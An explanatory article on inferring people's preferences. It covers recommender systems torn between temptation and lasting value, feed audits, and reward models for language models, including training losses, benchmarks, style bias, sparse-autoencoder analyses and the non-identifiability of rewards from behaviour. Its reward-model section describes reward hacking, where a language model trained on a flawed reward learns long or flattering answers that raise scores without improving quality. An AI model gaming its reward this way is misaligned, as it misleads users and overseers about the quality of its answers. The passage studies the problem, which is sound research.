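Recommending whatever people value most may not help them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes how one of its researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. In its model, each option has an enrichment score for its lasting value and a temptation score for its immediate appeal. The model assumes that people choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two scores, and that they put more weight on enrichment when they rate something, because rating involves more reflection.

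In this example, enrichment gets 25 per cent of the weight in choices and 75 per cent in ratings:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long historical film | 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Prank clips | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

A system that ranks by ratings recommends the film, but the user leaves to scroll and gains 1. A system that ranks by choices recommends the prank clips, and the user gains 2. The best single recommendation is the science show, which the user will watch, gaining 6. Adding the prank clips to the page would reduce the gain to 2 because the user would choose them instead, whereas in a standard choice model an extra option does no harm.

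Anwar and colleagues prove that if a platform knows all the scores and how likely each outside alternative is, it should always recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user goes elsewhere. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy beat ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. When the outside alternatives were more tempting and less enriching than the platform, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives.

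The simulated users followed the model, so these results don't show that real people choose this way. A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the data didn't include the recommendations users had seen, so the researchers had to simulate them. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone.

### What users would have to do

Users can try to correct a recommender system by ignoring items they would otherwise watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much this requires of users when the system maximises engagement. In the model, a user's reflective process determines whether they start an item, and their impulsive process determines how long they continue.

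Suppose a user values X at 1 and Y at 3, and the system gets 10 steps each time they start X and 4 each time they start Y. To make X the less attractive recommendation, the user has to start it less than 4/10 of the time, losing 1 with each refusal. If enough other users prefer X, the user may have to refuse it every time. Refusing is then worthwhile only for someone who looks more than 3/(3 − 1) = 1.5 interactions ahead. If X were worth 2.7 instead of 1, they would have to look more than 10 interactions ahead. A button for signalling disinterest would lower the 1.5 to about 1.3, provided that pressing it took very little effort.

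Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system can work out their strategies. The result still matters for preference learning because a strategic refusal is easy to misread. This user would gain 1 from watching X, but an ordinary choice model would infer from the refusal that X was worth less to the user than doing something else.

### Comparing engagement with what people say they want

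The most direct way to check an engagement-based system is to ask users about the items it picks for them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

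Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a very small difference. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Participants' stated preferences therefore agreed with time on the site for tweets as a whole but conflicted with it for political tweets.

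The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger than the comparison tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Participants' choices of whom to follow do not alone explain the difference, because the comparison tweets came from accounts they had chosen to follow.

The audit did not observe how people decide while scrolling, so its results could come from impulsive engagement or from participants who enjoy political arguments but prefer not to say so. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

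*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. Users said they valued posts by friends of another race as much as other friends' posts, but the feed ranked them lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. Friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that quick, automatic choices had introduced the bias into the feed's data.

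### Later satisfaction

A platform can also ask people afterwards whether they were glad of the time they spent. In the two-process model, their answers can help distinguish cases that look the same when judged by viewing time. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, users of Y gain another 0.75 with every extra episode, so longer sessions leave them more satisfied. Users of X gain an average of 1.2 from a session of one clip and about 1.4 from six or seven, but the average is below zero for sessions of 21 clips or more. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching.

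Return visits also help distinguish value from moreishness, because in this model the decision to come back comes from the reflective process. A change that lengthens sessions but drives some users away suggests more moreishness, while one that increases both session length and return visits suggests more value. Offering breaks is another test, since people who leave as soon as a break appears probably already had enough.

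The evidence differs between services. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Zielnicki and colleagues cite research linking engagement and variety to long-term satisfaction and retention, so they treat engagement as a good measure of a recommender's value to the firm. Choosing a film for the evening may well involve more reflection than moving on to the next post.

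### Inferring mental states from behaviour

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that designers should stop treating such cases as pure prediction problems. More data would improve predictions of what people click, but clicks would still be the wrong target for a service that aims to satisfy its users. They propose inversion, which uses psychology to work back from behaviour to the mental state that produced it, much as a submarine's sonar system uses physics to calculate distance from the time sound takes to return.

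One suggestion is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking takes little thought, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it takes more. Inversion is most needed for content that attracts many clicks but few complete readings. Giving more weight to the deliberate behaviours would reduce the bias without removing it. Suppose people favour posts by their own group by 30 per cent when they click and by 20 per cent when they comment. Fully deliberate choices might show a bias of 10 per cent or none, and determining which would require a quantitative theory of automatic behaviour. Psychologists have mostly established the direction of such effects rather than their size.

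They also suggest surveying a small sample and applying the results to similar people and content. If the survey shows that middle-aged users regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week and teenage athletes don't, a pantry that automatically orders food could treat the two groups differently without surveying every customer.

Search engines offer a precedent. Eye-tracking studies found that people click on results near the top of a page partly because they stop looking early. Designers used this finding to correct the click data and improve their rankings, without modeling everything in the searcher's mind. As of 2023, Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no general method for combining psychological models with machine learning in this way.

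### Are stated preferences a better standard?

Survey answers have an advantage over clicks because people give them when the next item is not tempting them. But treating reflective answers as true preferences means deciding whose judgement should count, and an experiment cannot settle that. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and accept that nobody can measure true preferences. They also note that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones, especially in situations where people have had practice.

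Stated preferences also contain errors. In the temptation model, temptation has some effect on ratings too, and a highly rated film does no good if nobody watches it. Ratings of single items can also fail to show that a session was too long, since someone might like every one of X's clips and still wish they had stopped after five.

Milli and colleagues tested a ranking based on stated preferences by selecting, from roughly twenty tweets per participant, the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same, whereas on Facebook, stated preferences had reduced bias towards people's own racial or religious group. People may therefore endorse their political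 bias on reflection. With only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, the test could not show whether participants would have welcomed more civil tweets from the other side.

The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile towards a political group. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own political side, but it relied on the designers' judgement about what is good for public debate as well as on what users said they wanted.

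Survey answers are the better guide when there is reason to suspect impulsive use, as with the political tweets. But a disagreement between survey answers and clicks does not by itself show which is closer to what the person values. Measuring satisfaction later could help settle this, but the Twitter audit covered a single point in time and did not test whether people would be happier after weeks of using the timeline they said they wanted.

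## Reward models for language models

Annotators compare two answers from a language model, which are free text. Designers in the allocation projects listed the features of each option beforehand, but nobody does this for the answers. The reward model has to be trained to find features in the text that predict which answer people choose, and these may differ from the features people cared about.

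### From comparisons to a score

For the PRISM dataset, about 1,400 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. One user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and recent sources are worth checking. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Liu and colleagues use this comparison to explain how a reward model learns.

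Developers start with a backbone, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They remove its last layer, which normally computes probabilities for the next word, and keep the list of numbers that fed into it, 4,096 of them in a model such as Llama 7B. After the backbone has processed the question and one answer, a new layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the answer's score, r. The score is a weighted sum of features, as in the food and heart projects, but here the backbone computes the features and nobody has named them.

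The developers score the chosen answer and the rejected answer separately, then calculate a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer and it scores 2 points higher than the Zuma answer, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the head and the backbone together to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs.

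RLHF then uses these scores to adjust the language model in small steps, trying to maximize:

average score − τ × divergence from the starting model

A larger τ keeps the language model closer to its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores 1 point higher. With τ = 0.5, the ideal solution gives the higher-scoring answer exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, times as often as the other, even if the extra point came from an error in the reward model. Developers can also use the scores without further training by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling.

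Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the same choice model but has no separate reward model. It reverses the relation in the last paragraph, so an answer's implied score depends on how much more often the language model gives it than the starting model did. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implied difference in score is β × log 4, where β plays the role of τ. With β = 0.5 this is 0.69, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of two thirds. DPO adjusts the language model directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It still assumes that one number per answer explains people's choices.

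### Features that were not the annotator's reasons

The user may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer because it was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and it had the style of GPT-4. The label doesn't record which of these features mattered, and putting more weight on any of them reduces the loss. If correct answers in a dataset tend to be long, a reward model can predict many choices from length alone. It will then score long wrong answers too highly, and RLHF will teach the language model to write at length. Scores then rise without the answers getting better, which researchers call reward hacking.

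In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a causal diagram to distinguish the features of an answer that cause people to prefer it from features, such as length or flattery, that merely accompany those causes. Both kinds can affect a reward model's score. By their standard, changing only an answer's length should leave its score unchanged. Their model splits the backbone's output into two parts, bases the score on one, and is trained to keep information about people's choices out of the other. They report higher accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery than with a standard reward model.

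Annotators sometimes choose an answer because it is longer. An annotator may want more detail, or may skim both answers and pick the one that looks thorough. A reward model that scores longer answers higher would match the second annotator's choices well but still be a poor guide to quality. Finding out which features the reward model uses is therefore a separate task from finding out why the annotator chose an answer, and the available checks differ in which task they address.

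| Check | What researchers compare | What it gives evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | The reward model's ranking and an answer key | Whether the ranking is right |
| Controlled edits | Rankings of the same content in different styles | What the reward model uses |
| Attribution to named features | Features of answers and either people's choices or the reward model's accuracy | The annotators or the reward model, respectively |
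| Sparse autoencoder on pairs of answers | Learned differences between answers and people's choices | What the annotators may have used |
| Sparse autoencoder in a reward model | Internal features and the score | What the reward model uses |
| Stated reasons | The reward model's written critique and an annotator's | Whether the two explanations agree |

### Benchmark accuracy

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Many models now score above 90 per cent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 per cent did not consistently come with higher scores on newer benchmarks.

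*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench because it sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For a question of the last kind, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score both "red" and "green" above any wrong answer without strongly favouring either. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version, and the best score at release was 77.2 per cent.

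The table compares INF-ORM, a leading open reward model with 70 billion parameters before Skywork-Reward-V2, with the best Skywork model, which has 8 billion.

| Benchmark | What counts as the right answer | INF-ORM | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The preferred answer in a prepared pair | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly the one correct answer of four | 76.5% | 86.5% |
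| PPE Preference | The answer a person chose | 64.2% | 79.8% |
| PPE Correctness | An answer that passes an objective check | 64.4% | 87.2% |
| RMB | The more helpful or less harmful answer | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| RM-Bench | The answer without a planted error | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| JudgeBench | The factually or logically correct answer | 70.2% | 83.4% |

These figures from 2025 are still competitive. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* listed the same Skywork model first in its comparison on RM-Bench. A month later, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reported that a small model that grades answers against a checklist scored 55.0 per cent on the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2. The next-best model in its comparison scored 41.9, but the Skywork model had already scored 67.8. Larger models that reason before judging beat the checklist model on RewardBench, RM-Bench and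 JudgeBench, so the ranking of reward models depends on the test.

Only PPE Preference directly tests agreement with people's own choices. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that it contains 16,038 comparisons, and both models in the table score lowest on it. Some of the shortfall may come from annotators, who don't always give the same rating twice. Malik and colleagues tested correctness instead because they consider preferences too subjective to serve as an answer key. A high score on their benchmark shows that a reward model recognizes good answers, including some that an annotator might have rejected.

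The Skywork models also learned from labels that annotators made with help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gave annotators search engines, guidelines for each question and assistance from language models. In a small trial, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels made with the full set of tools raised it by 3.2. Language models then filtered millions of further pairs. Training on pairs that the filter had discarded also improved accuracy once the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Part of the improvement in prediction on these benchmarks thus came from correcting people's choices, which is a different aim from reproducing how people choose.

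Benchmarks are imperfect guides to a reward model's usefulness. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores matched results from best-of-N sampling well. In RLHF, though, a high-scoring reward model could perform badly if its backbone came from a different family than the language model being trained.

### Controlled edits

Researchers can test whether style affects a score by changing an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. RM-Bench, one of two benchmarks that *RightDiff* (2026) uses to test reward models, does this with pairs of answers in which one contains a planted error. In easy pairs, the correct answer has the more polished style. In normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong answer is more polished.

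A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. Suppose instead that it gives 0.5 points for avoiding the error and 1 point for polish. The correct answer is then ahead by 1.5 in the easy pair and 0.5 in the normal one, but behind by 0.5 in the hard one. Several real models show this pattern:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma backbone, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
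| *Patterning in Practice* baseline, Gemma backbone, 9 billion | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama backbone, 8 billion | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best 8 billion | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

On hard pairs, the two Gemma models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which means they preferred the polished wrong answer more often than not. Testing on normal pairs alone would not have revealed this. The gap between easy and hard pairs is 4 points for the best Skywork model and 47 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

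The training data seems to explain much of the improvement, since the newest Skywork model is far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, which has a gap of 38 points. But data is not the only cause, because the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model was trained on the same curated collection as the larger ones and still has a gap of 36 points. Possibly, a model too weak to detect the planted error relies mostly on style.

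The edits change only the style, so a change in ranking shows that the reward model responds to style. Researchers can't tell whether annotators respond differently from the model without giving people the same edited pairs and seeing whether their choices also change.

### Attribution to named features

Another approach starts with a list of features people might care about and works out how much each contributes to a prediction. A common method, SHAP, adds a feature to many combinations of the others and averages the resulting changes in the prediction.

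In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied people's choices between step-by-step answers. They scored the answers on 12 attributes, including correctness, completeness and grammar, and trained a model to predict from these scores which answer people preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were generally among the strongest predictors. Other results depended on which language model scored the attributes. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, conciseness lowered an answer's predicted chance of being preferred when Gemini scored the attributes, but raised it when OLMo did. The study did not involve a reward model, so its results describe only the annotators' preferences, and only in terms of the attributes the researchers chose.

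In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova applied SHAP to the performance of reward models. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times on different samples of people's choices, with each pair of answers included in 20 runs and left out of five. If the average probability of the person's choice is 0.9 when training included the pair and 0.3 when it didn't, the pair has a memorization score of 0.6. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the reward model has generalized to that pair from others.

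The researchers used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset in which all the answers to a given prompt come from the same language model. Automatic tools annotated each answer with 84 features: 28 emotions, 23 conversational acts, 16 behaviours such as complying or adding a disclaimer, nine measures of length and complexity, four of politeness, three of sycophancy and one of how human the language model made itself sound. The researchers then measured how well these features, together with information about the users and models, predicted the reward models' performance on each pair of answers.

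The reward models generalized most readily to pairs where the chosen answer was longer, more complex or more compliant. When a person preferred a shorter answer or a refusal, the models often predicted the wrong choice unless they had trained on that pair. They had learned to favor longer, more complex or more compliant answers and had memorized the exceptions. This is evidence that their accuracy on familiar data overstates how well they predict people's choices between new answers.

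The reward models also memorized traces of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, performance depended heavily on which language model had written each answer. A reward model could get the South Africa comparison right by detecting GPT-4's style, even if it had not learned who the president was. In Community Alignment, performance depended in a similar way on a separately recruited group of less-educated users.

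The pairs that the reward models memorized tended to be ones where people had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize the difficult ones. The loss may encourage models to memorize obvious pairs because it keeps falling after the ranking is right. For example, increasing the chosen answer's lead from 2 points to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02.

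The conclusions were the same with a larger backbone. However, the features explained only 52 per cent of the variation in performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38 per cent in Community Alignment. The researchers also stress that they found only associations. Longer answers may differ in ways that the 84 features don't capture, and only edits to the answers or to the model's internal state could show what caused the scores.

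### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A list of features drawn up in advance can miss ones that matter, so researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find features from the data. This small network rewrites a long list of numbers, such as a language model's internal activations, as a combination of learned features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers then ask a language model to describe what the texts that activate each feature have in common.

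Movva, Milli and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets of human choices in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first released in October 2025). They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained the autoencoder on the differences. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. The researchers then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

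A simple model using these few features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In LMArena, the dataset from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. Preferences also differed between datasets. Jokes and informal language helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in PRISM.

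A feature can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability usually had little to do with the question. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

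Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, which allowed a partial check of the features. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. The method had not used the explanations, so the match is evidence that the features capture some of what annotators thought mattered. However, a language model judged the matches, and the high rate for inactive features suggests that many feature descriptions were broad enough to fit by chance.

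None of this shows directly what a reward model trained on the same choices would use to score answers. Movva and colleagues tested this for refusals by swapping the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had tended to choose an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in 8.9 per cent of RewardBench 2's safety questions, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training on the swapped labels raised this to 46.2 per cent, with no clear loss of accuracy elsewhere. The original model had therefore learned from these pairs to score refusals low, which in this case matched the annotators' preference.

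Other researchers look inside the reward model. An early attempt, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a reward model with 7 billion parameters to find the features most responsible for changes in its score. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the autoencoder part of the reward model. They kept the first half of a Llama model's layers, passed the output through the autoencoder, and calculated the score as a weighted sum of its features. The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

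One feature responds to calculations and programming and has a weight of +0.0008, while another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. Changing a feature's weight changes the scores of only the answers that activate that feature. The researchers adjusted a set of safety features, which shifted the scores of the targeted answers and barely changed the rest.

In this design, the breakdown of the score is exact because the score has no other inputs. The feature descriptions are less certain because GPT-4o wrote them after reading examples. A feature with a positive weight may also have little effect on a comparison. If both answers to a mathematics question activate the calculation feature equally, it adds the same amount to each score and doesn't change the difference between them.

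Even a clearly described feature may not be a reason people prefer one answer to another. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a simple reward model from the most prominent features inside Gemma 2. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the top ten features include one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another as joking, pranks and fooling. A person might well reject an answer because it is untrue. Joking is more likely to be correlated with untruth in the data, and a reward model that relied on it could give a true answer a lower score for being told as a joke.

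### Comparing stated reasons

Some reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. A model can choose correctly but explain its choice poorly, even though the critique appears to reveal its reasons. In one example, a model and an annotator preferred the same answer about the causes of the French Revolution. The annotator rejected the other answer for historical errors, but the model called both answers factually correct and praised the winner's structure.

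Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often reward models choose the same answer as a person but give a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices, and had a language model compare the arguments in the reward model's critique with those in the annotator's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as the annotator, its critique was flawed by this measure 26 per cent of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

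The problem was much rarer in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to reach the right answer by accident. When a model judges which of two answers a person prefers, a guess is right half the time. Accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the reasoning behind a preference than about the reasoning behind a solution to an equation.

The researchers checked their measure on 49 critiques they had labelled themselves, which is a small sample. The best version that compared only the main arguments agreed with their labels 92 per cent of the time, while the same language model agreed 73 per cent of the time when asked to judge the critiques directly. A mismatch doesn't prove that a critique is wrong, because two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons.

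Wang and colleagues then used the annotators' explanations in training. A reward model earned 1 point for choosing correctly and a bonus if its critique shared enough of the annotator's main arguments. After about 70 training steps, models trained this way chose more accurately than models rewarded only for the correct choice, so the explanations evidently contained useful information that the choices lacked. But training a model to write the annotator's reasons doesn't guarantee that it chooses for those reasons, and the annotator's own explanation may leave out what determined the choice.

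## What accurate prediction does and does not show

The most common way to check a choice model is to measure its accuracy on choices set aside before fitting, as Lee and colleagues and Zilberstein and colleagues both did. This check, called held-out testing, guards against overfitting. A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce every choice in its training data, including the accidental ones, but it will then do badly on new choices.

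A model that accurately predicts people's choices on questions held out from training has learned a pattern that carries over to new questions. However, the held-out questions usually come from the same survey or website as the training questions and cover the same range of options. Two rules that make the same predictions across that range get the same score, even if people use only one of them.

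### Two rules with the same score

Patient A has one dependent and would gain ten years of life, while patient B has three dependents and would gain eight. The weighted sum from the first section adds 0.5 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year. A threshold rule might instead add 0.5 for having any dependents, however many, and 0.2 for each year. If nobody in a survey has more than one dependent, the two rules give every patient the same utility and every choice the same probability. They differ on A and B:

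| | 0.5 for each dependent | 0.5 for any dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 |
| Utility of B | 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1 | 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Adding a few such questions to a test barely changes the overall score. Suppose a person follows the threshold rule, and 50 of 1,000 reserved questions are like this one. The threshold rule predicts A each time and is right about 30 times, while the weighted sum predicts B and is right about 20 times. If they are right equally often on the other 950 questions, their overall accuracy differs by about one percentage point, although they would give this kidney to different patients. Models with quite different rules also predict people's real choices about kidneys with nearly equal accuracy.

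To find out which rule someone uses, researchers have to ask questions for which the rules make different predictions. Answers about patients with no dependents or one would not help, however many researchers collected. Twenty-five answers to the question about A and B would typically be about 20 times as probable under the right rule as under the wrong one. If B had five dependents, the probability of choosing A would be 0.17 under the weighted sum and still 0.60 under the threshold rule, so seven answers would be enough to reach that ratio.

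Well-chosen questions distinguish only between rules that someone has thought of. Under a third rule, each additional dependent adds fewer points than the last, so that the total grows with the square root of the number of dependents, and the probability of choosing A is 0.51. Researchers who considered only the first two rules might mistake this nearly even split for indecision.

Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about models of human vision, gives the general principle that data support a claim only if the test could have shown the claim to be false. A held-out test can easily show that a rule fails to predict a certain kind of choice. To show that people don't use the rule, the test must include questions where their actual rule would lead to different answers.

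### Behaviour that fits opposite rewards

Some explanations of a person's choices predict the same answers to every possible question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

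They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that further watching would add nothing. Even then, the behaviour is compatible with any reward function whatsoever, given a suitable planner. Suppose someone always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. Three explanations fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for choosing the patient with more dependents | What a system serving this reward would do |
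|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1, and 0 for the other patient | Choose the same patient |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1, and 0 for the other patient | Choose the other patient |
| Follows a fixed habit and ignores rewards | 0, and 0 for the other patient | Treat both choices as equally good |

The Bradley-Terry model excludes the second explanation by assumption. Every probability would stay the same if we reversed the sign of every utility and supposed that people tend to choose the option with the lower utility. Anyone who fits the model therefore assumes that people tend to choose what they favour. This assumption is easier to accept for a considered answer about kidneys than for the choices of someone who has been unable to stop watching short clips.

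The ambiguity matters once a system acts on the reward it has inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the observed human behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the table come close to this minimum because each consists of the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 point for doing this".

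A preference for short programs favours the unrealistic explanations, because a realistic one needs more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that across and within cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

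Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. They prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols. The proof assumes a programming language in which these reversals are short to write. Their conclusions also hold for measures of simplicity that account for running time.

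A normative assumption would help. This is a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and it cannot come from observation alone. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Researchers might build in a few and learn the rest from data. For example, one method starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit a person who errs systematically.

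Information about the decision process can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She might want the money, or she might want Bob to win so that he feels flattered. In this hand, the two rewards are opposites, but Alice could reach the same call through different steps. If she wants the money, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls because they are above one half. If she wants to lose, she estimates her chances from Bob's confidence and calls because they are below one half. An observer who could see these steps would still need to know what they meant, for instance that one quantity was Alice's estimate of her chance of winning.

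### When the assumed human model is wrong

Most methods assume that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues on cases where this assumption fails because people repeat the same mistake. Suppose someone means to stop after one video but carries on 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would estimate the utility of carrying on as 1.4 higher than that of stopping, and more observations would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Evans and colleagues instead inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, which works for the biases the researchers include.

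An error in the assumed rule can distort the inferred utilities in a similar way. Suppose a person follows the threshold rule, but the modeller fits a weighted sum. In half the questions, one patient has no dependents and the other has one. In the other half, one patient has one dependent and the other has three. Both patients in a question would gain the same number of years. The person chooses the patient with more dependents 62 per cent of the time in the first half and 50 per cent in the second. The best-fitting weight is about 0.1 per dependent. If the weight estimated from other questions is 0.2 per year of life, a first dependent is worth half a year of life in the model but two and a half years to the person.

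The size of the error also depends on the questions asked. Fitting the same wrong model to only the first half of the questions would give a weight of 0.5, which is correct for the patients in those questions but too high for every dependent after the first. A similar mismatch arises when people judge clips of behaviour by regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best available decisions, but the modeller assumes they add up the rewards in each clip.

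Errors of this kind can be serious when a system acts on its estimates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 study of robot obedience by Smitha Milli and three co-authors as evidence that a system with a wrong model of a person's reward can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

With enough data on people's choices, a neural network can predict them without anyone specifying a decision rule. Choices between gambles are a good test because psychologists have many established theories to compare with the network. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes how the results changed as the data grew. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles for fitting, models by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning, and the winner combined several known heuristics. In a later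 competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won.

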